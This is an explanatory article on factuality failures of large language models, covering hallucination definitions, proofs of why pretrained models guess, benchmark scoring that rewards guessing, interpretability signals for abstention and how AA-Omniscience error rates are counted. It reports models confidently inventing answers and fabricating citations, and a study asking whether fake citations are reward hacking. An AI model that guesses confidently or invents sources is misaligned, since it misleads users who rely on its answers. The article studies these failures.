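# Factuality failures of large language models: invented references, outdated knowledge, confident wording and the halo effect

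## What counts as a factuality failure

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by continuing the text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them factual questions, such as when a law took effect, who wrote a paper or whether a museum opens on Mondays. Some of the answers are wrong. Others are right but cite a source that does not support them, or are worded with more certainty than the model's accuracy justifies. The term "factuality failure" loosely covers all of these cases, in which an answer leads its reader to believe something false or to trust a claim more than the evidence warrants.

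### How a model produces an answer

In pretraining, one stage of building a language model, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody labels the statements in the collection true or false. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, the training data contain only examples of fluent language, so the model learns facts the same way it learns other patterns in the text. This works better for a fact repeated in thousands of documents than for a birthday that appears once. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues,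 2023) describes research linking a model's success on a factual question to the number of pretraining documents about its topic. The training data also contain little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff.

Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers give it sample answers to imitate, and they reward outputs that human raters prefer. In mathematics and coding, where software can check a result, they can reward correctness directly. Few everyday questions about the world can be checked this way, and the rewards can favour guessing over admitting ignorance.

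To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The software picks one and adds it to the end, and this repeats until the answer is complete. Many recent models first write out intermediate reasoning in the same way. A model that uses only its weights is answering closed-book. With retrieval, the software first fetches documents, often through a web search, and adds them to the model's input along with the question.

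In the keynote talk *Facts Unveiled*, Atanasova (2024) compares closed-book answers, which a model gives from memory, with answers based on a supplied passage. The example question is which team has won the most football World Cups. The closed-book answer is Brazil, with five titles, "as of my last update in April 2023", and the answer based on the passage is also Brazil. But the two methods can disagree, and so can two documents or two attempts from memory. In the same slides, another closed-book answer puts Italy first with four titles, and a second document puts Germany first.

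### The basic terms

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In its example, a widely used chatbot gave three different titles when asked for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher. All three were wrong, as were its three attempts at Kalai's birthday.

Researchers have not settled on one definition of hallucination. Elsewhere on the same page, OpenAI describes it more narrowly, as a model "confidently" generating an untrue answer. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, follows the narrower sense, and its annotators do not count a cautious answer as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark, defines hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the user's input, and factuality as agreement with established world knowledge. Under these definitions, a model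 that repeats a popular error from its training data has made a factual mistake without hallucinating. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats these overlapping schemes as a sign that the field is still working out its categories.

The plain definition is probably the most useful for someone reading an answer, because it depends only on whether the statement is false and treats confidence separately. Under the *HalluScore* rule, a model might improve its score by putting "probably" in front of its false statements, which would give the reader more warning but leave the statements just as false.

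Factuality is whether a statement agrees with the facts of the world. For example, it is factual that Brazil had won five men's World Cups by 2023, but not that Italy had won the most. Grounding is whether a statement is supported by the document it cites or the document the model was given. If an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a model's summary says the regulator rejected it, the summary is ungrounded regardless of what the regulator did. Wang and colleagues describe a test for grounding from earlier research, in which a passage is attributable to some evidence if a listener would agree with the sentence "According to this evidence, …" followed by the passage. The test does not check whether the evidence is correct, so a faithful summary of a mistaken article is grounded but false.

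Abstention means declining to answer, or replying "I don't know". For the question about Kalai's birthday, that reply would have been less useful than the right date but better than three wrong ones. Studies count such replies differently, which changes the error rates they report.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model attaches "80% sure" to ten dates and eight are right, its confidence fits its accuracy. If it attaches "99% sure" to the same ten dates, it is overconfident, though it has made no more mistakes. A model can also be perfectly calibrated and not much use: one that is right half the time and always reports 50% qualifies. The Brier score, one of the measures that Wang and colleagues list, penalises both problems:

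$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability that claim $i$ is right, and $o_i$ is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The ten dates score 0.16 at "80% sure" and about 0.20 at "99% sure". The model that is right half the time scores 0.25.

### The Augenstein list

*Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, October 2023) was an early attempt to list what goes wrong. The preprint has 18 authors, including computer scientists and professional fact-checkers. Its list has nine items, some better supported than others.

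| Item | The worry | What the preprint offers in support |
|---|---|---|
| Undersourcing | Coherent text lacks credible sources | An audit of search engines that write answers |
| Truthfulness | Output contains nonsense or factual errors | Several tests, including one where ChatGPT scored 80% on clinical questions and 36% on "evidence-based" ones |
| Confident tone | Without hedges, false statements sound authoritative | No citation under this item |
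| Fluent style | Smooth, first-person prose persuades | A study of political persuasion and a review of how people judge truth |
| Direct use | Conversations are private, so fact-checkers never see the errors | Mostly argument |
| Ease of access | Anyone can run a model on a laptop, including people who mean harm | Examples of freely downloadable models |
| Halo effect | Skill on one topic leads users to expect it on every topic | A Wikipedia article |
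| Public perception | Users take the model for a knowledge base or a better search engine | An attorney who gave a court fake cases from ChatGPT |
| Unreliable evaluation | Tests of factuality are weak, and models may have met the questions in training | A range of benchmarks and metrics |

This is a perspective article and reports no experiments of its own. Even its better-supported items need care. Under undersourcing, the preprint describes nearly half of the sentences in the audited answers as "lacking citations". But the audit, by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, measured whether citations fully supported the sentences. According to its abstract, which Atanasova reproduces, they did so for 51.5% of them. The remainder can include sentences with a citation that does not fully support them.

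The article is also about the chatbots of 2023, chiefly ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard, so some of its details are dated. For example, it says that language models typically lack access to up-to-date sources, but products like ChatGPT now ordinarily have web access. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its GPT-5 model hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, though it still did so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists non-existent citations and biographies among current failures, and warns that users trust wrong outputs because they sound fluent and confident.

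*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the revised version as Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues (2024), *Factuality challenges in the era of large language models*. Its summary table has eight entries and is reproduced in Augenstein (2026), *Understanding LLMs’ Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. The table no longer includes direct use, ease of access or public perception. Outdated knowledge has its own entry, and citation gaps and grounding deficiency replace undersourcing. The halo effect now has a research reference, but only for the problem itself.

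A survey by Wang and colleagues, from the same year as the preprint, instead sorts errors by technical cause. One cause is missing information. General-purpose models failed to name the chief executive of the insurer Generali, while BloombergGPT, built for finance, answered correctly. Another is outdated information, as when ChatGPT, with training data up to September 2021, answered that Russia had not attacked Kyiv. A third is conflicting information. In one example, the retrieved documents described two men called James Vincent, one who had died in California and one whom a jury had convicted of murder, and the model gave a date of death without mentioning that there were two men. The survey also covers failures of reasoning, documents that distract the model, and early errors that grow as the text continues.

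A scheme like this helps an engineer decide what to repair, but it has no category for a confident tone or a halo effect because it leaves out how readers respond to the text. The Augenstein list covers readers' responses, but it mixes properties of the text with conditions of use (private conversations, cheap access) and a difficulty for researchers (weak tests). The last two may make errors more common or harder to catch, but they are not errors in the answer itself.

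### Content, wording and the reader's inference

The remaining failures can mostly be grouped by where the fault lies, and four of them concern what the answer states. A false claim is incorrect, while an outdated fact was once true but no longer is. A fabricated reference names a work that does not exist, while an unsupported citation leads to a real source that does not back the claim. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, similarly distinguishes factual contradiction, where output conflicts with real-world facts, from factual fabrication, where it presents something non-existent as real. The difference matters in practice because an invented book has no correct version to compare it with. Atanasova gives an example of an unsupported citation from the 2023 audit, in which an answer claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope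 had taken the first direct image of an exoplanet, but the NASA page it cited reported only that researchers had used the telescope to confirm an exoplanet.

Confident wording and fluent style are matters of phrasing, and neither makes a statement false. They are also separate from each other, since a sentence like "I am not sure, but it probably dates from 1874" is fluent but hedged.

The halo effect occurs when a reader sees a model do well on one subject and so trusts it on another. This inference can mislead even when every sentence so far has been correct, because performance varies a lot between subjects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

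An invented answer about an invented lighthouse shows how these failures mix:

> The Skerrin Point lighthouse certainly began service in 1874. Three generations of the Dunmore family kept its lamp, as Ellen Varga recounts in *Keepers of Skerrin Point* (1998). According to the county heritage register, it is the tallest lighthouse on the coast. Visitors can climb the tower every weekend from April to October, according to the lighthouse trust's website.

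Suppose the lighthouse really began service in 1871. The first sentence is then a false claim, and a reader could discover the error by checking a reliable local history. The wrong date also shows that the confident wording, "certainly", was misplaced in this case. To learn whether the chatbot overstates its confidence in general, a reader would have to collect many of its "certainly" statements and count how many are true.

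Ellen Varga's book does not exist, so the second sentence contains a fabricated reference. Searching library catalogues for the author and title should give reason to suspect this. The search would not settle whether the Dunmores kept the lamp, and that claim might be true.

The heritage register exists and has an entry for the lighthouse, but the entry gives no heights, so the third sentence is an unsupported citation. Confirming that the register exists would not reveal the problem; someone has to read the entry. Here too, the claim could be correct.

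The last sentence passes that test because the trust's page does list weekend visits. But the page dates from last year, and the trust closed the tower for repairs this spring. The fact is outdated although the citation is sound, and a reader can discover this only by checking a newer source or phoning the trust.

All four sentences are equally smooth, including the bad ones. To test whether smooth writing makes readers more likely to believe a claim, a researcher would have to give one group the smooth sentences and another the same claims in clumsy prose, then compare how many claims each group accepts.

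If the person asking had spent the morning repairing a spreadsheet with the same chatbot, and every formula had worked, they might have trusted the lighthouse answer without checking it. Trusting the chatbot on one subject because it did well on another is the halo effect. Rereading the answer would not reveal this mistake, but testing the chatbot on local history, separately from spreadsheets, would show how often it is right on that subject.

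## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

In November 2025, researchers asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it did not know or asked where the letters came from. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) uses this example to introduce an explanation of why models guess.

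According to this explanation, pretraining makes a model prone to plausible falsehoods even if all its training data is true. Post-training could correct this, but developers compare models on tests that give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know", so models keep guessing. The claim about pretraining is based on mathematical proofs, and the claim about tests on simple arithmetic and a less certain assumption about how developers respond to scores.

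### From generating text to judging it

A pretrained model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so it can be used to classify text as valid if the probability is above a cut-off and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model that classifies text badly in this way must also generate many errors. This result is useful because researchers have studied yes-or-no classification for decades and know fairly well when it fails.

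In the proof, $\mathcal{X}$ is a finite set of plausible texts, which divides into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text comes from a distribution $p$ that contains no errors, and $\hat{p}$ is the model's own distribution after pretraining. Half the items in the judge's test come from $p$, so they are valid, and the other half are random picks from $\mathcal{E}$. The judge accepts a text $x$ if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of errors. Theorem 1 is then:

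$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2 \cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that a text the model generates is an error, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"). The ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. The last term, $\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})|$, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model generates texts above the cut-off (the set $\mathcal{T}$) and how often they occur in the training distribution.

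Suppose the plausible texts are statements like "this person was born on this day", covering 1,000 people and 365 days, and the model has no information about any of these people. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model spreads its probability evenly, so each statement gets 1/365,000. This is below the cut-off of 1/364,000, so the judge rejects every statement. The judge is right about the false half of the test and wrong about the true half, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 0.5. No statement is above the cut-off, so $\delta$ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. Counting directly gives the same figure, since 364 of every 365 guesses are wrong.

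The factor of two comes from the 50/50 test. An error above the cut-off makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, over twice as much. For valid texts below the cut-off, the argument relies on the model being calibrated. If such texts make up 30% of the training distribution, a well-calibrated model must generate texts from below the cut-off about 30% of the time. Each valid text below the cut-off has a tiny probability, so all of them together can account for only a little of that 30%, and the rest must be errors.

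This bound is informative only when each question has many wrong answers for every right one. For true-or-false questions, the ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is about 1, which makes the bound uninformative. A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions.

The calibration measured by $\delta$ is also a much weaker condition than agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Even the ignorant model in the birthday example meets it perfectly. Kalai and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small after pretraining because pretraining optimises a model's predictions. If a model gave the texts above the cut-off too much total probability, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training would tend to make that change.

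### Facts that appear only once

Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so pretrained models rarely get them wrong. For arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the hallucination rate from the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. Capitals of countries appear often, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models seldom get them wrong.

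The bound concerns birthdays that the model has never seen, so it would hold even if the model memorised every birthday in its training data. The singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, is used to estimate how common those unseen birthdays are. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If any given training example had arrived last, its fact would have been new at that point only if it appeared nowhere else in the data. The share of singletons is therefore roughly the chance that the next example will contain a new fact.

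The full bound has some slack in it. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} + \delta \ge s - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \frac{2}{K}$$

where $s$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples and $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 if every question asks for a birthday). With a million examples, the term in $N$ takes about 12 percentage points off the bound. With 100 million it takes off about 1.5, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of roughly 18%, minus whatever $\delta$ is.

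Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of this bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This result is compatible with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

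They then fine-tuned four small language models (two versions each of T5 and GPT-2) on invented biographies to test whether making a model overconfident about some true facts would reduce hallucination, as it might if miscalibration lowers the bound. In the smaller T5 model, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%, with no loss of accuracy on direct questions. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition made hallucination worse, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%.

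The predicted relationship shows up in practice, at least in models that are tiny by current standards, but the remedy looks fragile. The check is also not entirely independent. The published version lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech. These match the initials and employers of Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who proved the original bound.

Some errors don't involve rare facts. OpenAI's preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Language models process text in chunks such as "D", "EEP" and "SEE", which makes letters hard to count. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, got the answer right by spelling the word out first.

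Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. Publications usually appear in many places, including CVs, web pages and other papers' bibliographies, so the singleton rate should be low. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. That could well be right, but the singleton bound did not predict it.

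### Why guessing wins on a test

Post-training can break the calibration that the pretraining proof relies on, so the proof does not show that a finished assistant must guess. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues therefore need a different argument for why guessing persists, and they base it on how models' answers are scored.

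Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Answering earns 0.6 points on average, and abstaining earns 0. If the test instead deducts 3 points for a wrong answer, answering earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so abstaining is better.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering at 60% | Score for "I don't know" | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
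|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | 0 | 90% |

If a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points and "I don't know" scores zero, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$. When $L$ is 0, any nonzero chance is enough. A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so on average it scores better than not answering. Web search does not remove this incentive, because a search sometimes finds nothing, and guessing then still scores better than saying so.

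Some exams for people discourage guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, but most tests for models do not. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks as they stood in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4, less than the 5 or 6 given to a "fair" reply containing hallucinations.

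On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. The company's newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it made more than three times as many errors.

When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers counted, it stopped declining to answer. Its correct answers rose to 21.8% and its wrong ones to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed the same, it got fewer than one in ten of the previously declined questions right, compared with more than four in ten of those it had already answered. It had therefore mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, but scoring only for accuracy gave it no credit for doing so.

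It is harder to show that such marks cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, so whatever raises the scores tends to spread. This seems plausible, but the survey of benchmarks cannot show how strong the effect is. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA.

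### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues propose including the marking scheme in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. For example, if correct answers earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 1, the model should abstain when it is less than 50% likely to be right. They would add these instructions to the main benchmarks, because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on the leaderboards that developers care about. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) prompted 11 leading models with a version in which a wrong answer loses 100 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than about 99% likely to be right.

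Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would change which methods look good. In February 2026, they ran four leading models on SimpleQA with and without a consistency check, a simple technique for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise it abstains. This should catch many guesses, because guesses tend to vary between attempts, but it would miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

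In the table below, each cell gives the average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Wrong answers cost 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Wrong answers cost 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
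| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed many errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. GPT-5's error rate, which is the difference between the first two scores, fell from about 44% to 14%, while its accuracy fell by 7 points.

With open rubrics, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty (0, 1, 3 and 9). The result at 0 is weaker evidence for the check because it tests a different technique. At that penalty the model must always guess, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers.

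The second column also shows that a penalty of 1 favours the check even when the model is not told about the penalty. Stating the rule seems to improve the model's behaviour without any check. Grok 4, for instance, rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three in four of a model's attempted answers were right, even though the prompt specified how confident it had to be to answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

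This experiment examined which method an evaluator would prefer and did not train any model on open rubrics. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely attach a confidence threshold to their questions. An assistant has to infer that a mistake about an elevator's weight limit matters more than a mistake about an acronym, and a test that always states the penalty cannot measure this ability.

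### Signals inside the model

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal signal that its answer is likely to be wrong. Interpretability researchers, who study models' internal activity, have found such signals. In 2024, Javier Ferrando and colleagues reported features in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to whether the model recognises a name. By strengthening these features, they could make a model refuse questions about well-known people or invent details about unknown ones.

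In 2025, Anthropic described a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined to answer by default, but features for familiar names switched that default off. If a name is familiar but the model has not learned the fact in question, the default can still be switched off, and the model then makes up an answer.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why models still answer when such signals are present, using ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every possible first word. The researchers calculated a margin by subtracting the highest score for any word that starts an abstention, such as "Unsure", from the highest score for any word that starts an answer. The margin is positive when the answer word scores higher, and its sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of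 cases.

When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time on average, where chance would be 50%. But the margin was zero or positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models tended to answer those.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision whether to answer to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. Components in the earlier layers made answering more likely, and those in later layers made it less likely, but often too weakly. Multiplying the effect of the later components by as much as 1,000 left the number of wrongly answered questions largely unchanged. Training a small separate program to read the activity of these components and decide whether to answer worked better. It made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did, which suggests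 that the model had information it was not using.

These results do not transfer directly to questions about birthdays. The unanswerable questions either had no definitive answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information. A question that has an answer the model has not learned may be harder to detect.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Theorem 1 rules out having few errors and a small $\delta$ at the same time when many valid statements are impossible to tell from false ones. According to OpenAI's preprint, this does not mean that language models will always hallucinate. A program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in the sense of $\delta$, because it would say "I don't know" far more often than its training text does.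 Hallucination is therefore statistically favoured in pretrained models but not inevitable in finished assistants.

In its announcement of the work, OpenAI adds that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. A model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to judge which questions it can answer. But a model that avoids errors by declining nearly everything is not much use. The theorem does not address the practical question of how many errors abstention can remove before it removes too many good answers.

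The assumption of error-free training data favors the models, since real data contain mistakes that they can repeat. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala treats any statement that the source of the training documents can produce as a fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The *Nature* article instead separates valid texts from errors directly and adds questions and abstentions, which brings the mathematics closer to the ordinary meaning of hallucination.

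*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes a more basic objection to the incentive argument. It argues that better benchmarks cannot teach a language model when to abstain, because the model "has no mechanism for detecting absence of grounding". At most, the model would learn to produce "I don't know" in contexts like those where the phrase appeared in its training data. The results of Nguyen and colleagues count against the strong form of this claim, because the models they tested carried a usable signal that a question was unanswerable. That signal may itself be only a learned pattern, but its accuracy matters more to users, and 81% leaves plenty of room for error.

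### Testing the incentive explanation

If rewards teach models to guess, post-training should make some kinds of fabrication worse. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this with 900 questions about law, science and medicine. It compared freely downloadable models at successive stages of training, with each post-trained model's own pretrained version as the baseline. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for sources sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not, overall, in the pretrained ones.

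This fits the incentive account, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Post-training teaches models to do what users ask, so a model asked for citations it does not have may invent them to comply.

Naboulsi planned a comparison to help separate the effect of incentives from that of ignorance. Some questions had a real but obscure source that a model was unlikely to have memorised, and others had no correct source. A model that fabricates only because it cannot find the reference should behave much the same on both. Before collecting data, Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it did not. The study's answer to whether fake citations are a response to rewards is "possibly, but not proven", and Naboulsi concludes that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

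*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) changed the reward for "I don't know" replies, though not for citations. It rewarded models for abstaining during a form of reinforcement learning in which software checks the answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models, and adjusting the reward shifted the balance between accuracy and errors. So incentives can reduce guessing, whether or not benchmark scores caused it. The experiments included mathematics problems. Applying the same method to a birthday that appears in one obituary would require a grader that has the right date.

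## How often models are wrong, and how the rate is counted

Tests of short factual answers avoid the missing-grader problem by asking only questions whose answers the testers already have. Testers must still choose what to count as an error, and depending on that choice, one model's results on one test can legitimately give an error rate of 12% or 57%.

### Grading a short answer

AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test run by the company Artificial Analysis. The testers tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and add that declining is better than being wrong. Another language model then compares the reply with a reference answer.

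*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its grades with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct because it lacks the required precision, and "28.0" is incorrect. "I'm not certain of the exact value" counts as not attempted. SimpleQA grades replies only as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

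If $c$ replies are correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect, and the model abstains $a$ times, the same results give three error rates:

$$\text{errors per question} = \frac{i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{errors per attempted answer} = \frac{i}{c+p+i}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers, partial answers and questions the model declined to answer. The test's main result is a net score, the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions. This is the marking scheme from the previous section with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

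Version 1.1 of the test, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Claude Fable 5.2, running at its highest effort setting, "max", ranks first on Artificial Analysis' regularly updated results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its accuracy is 79% and its net score is 67, so it must have answered about 12 questions in 100 incorrectly. The remaining 9 were partial answers or abstentions. If all 9 were abstentions, the model attempted 91 questions and got 13% of those wrong. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, or 12 of the 21 questions it didn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis rounds its published figures, so the exact rate could be between about 51% and 63%.

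Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gives at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, whatever its accuracy. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1, the highest net score among the models it had measured, including Argon, was 48, from Claude Opus 5.5. With a net score of 48 or less and a 4% hallucination rate, Argon can have answered at most about half the questions correctly.

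| | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Gemini 4 Argon (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per 100 questions | 79 | about 50 at most |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | about 12 | about 2 to 4 |
| Wrong share of attempted answers | about 13% | about 4% if accuracy is 50% |
| Hallucination rate | about 57% | 4% |

The share of Argon's attempted answers that were wrong would exceed Fable's only if Argon got fewer than about 21% of the questions right. So Argon very probably has lower error rates than Fable on all three measures, but Fable answered many more questions correctly.

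An older comparison on the original test has fewer unknowns. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon had 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 63% and 51%. That is about 8 wrong answers per 100 questions for Argon and 19 or 20 for Astra. Their net scores were almost identical, at 42 and 43, because Astra's extra correct answers offset its extra errors. The two versions of the test are not directly comparable, so Argon's fall from 15% to 4% does not by itself show that the model improved.

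### Choosing a rate

Someone deciding whether to believe a model's answer needs to know what share of its attempted answers are wrong. Abstentions are irrelevant because the model has already answered. On questions like these, about one Fable answer in eight would be wrong.

Errors per question matter more to a company that asks a model 1,000 such questions and copies the answers into a database. With Fable it would get about 120 wrong entries, and with Argon perhaps 20 to 40. But Argon would leave at least 480 entries blank or only partly right, compared with about 90 for Fable.

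The hallucination rate is useful to someone who expects the model to lack an answer. For example, a developer might write software that starts a web search whenever the model declines to answer, which works only if the model declines instead of making something up. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low accuracy and a low hallucination rate may suit such a system.

However, the hallucination rate is a poor guide to how often a model is wrong overall, because it covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%. The rate also covers different questions for different models. Fable's is based on about 21% of the questions, which are presumably harder on average than the half or more that Argon's is based on.

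Very small models can do well on this measure. LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion weights, has the third-lowest hallucination rate in the current results, at 8%. On the original test, Artificial Analysis at one point ranked a model with about a billion weights first, at 1%. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this net score would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch.

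Whether Fable or Argon is better therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. If Argon gets half the questions right and 2% wrong, the two models tie when a wrong answer subtracts about three times as many points as a right answer adds. That penalty is probably too high for trivia and too low for drug doses.

Published accounts sometimes get the denominator wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, describes the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It then reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but these cannot both be shares of the same total. The 88% applies to the 46% of replies that were not correct, so the model was wrong on about 40 questions in 100. Similarly, the 91% that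 TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported for another Google model does not mean that nine in ten of its answers were false.

None of these figures predicts how often a model will be wrong about everyday matters. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The developers wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they tried them on leading models to make sure they were difficult. Models are also told to decline when unsure, which makes the test unlike ordinary use.

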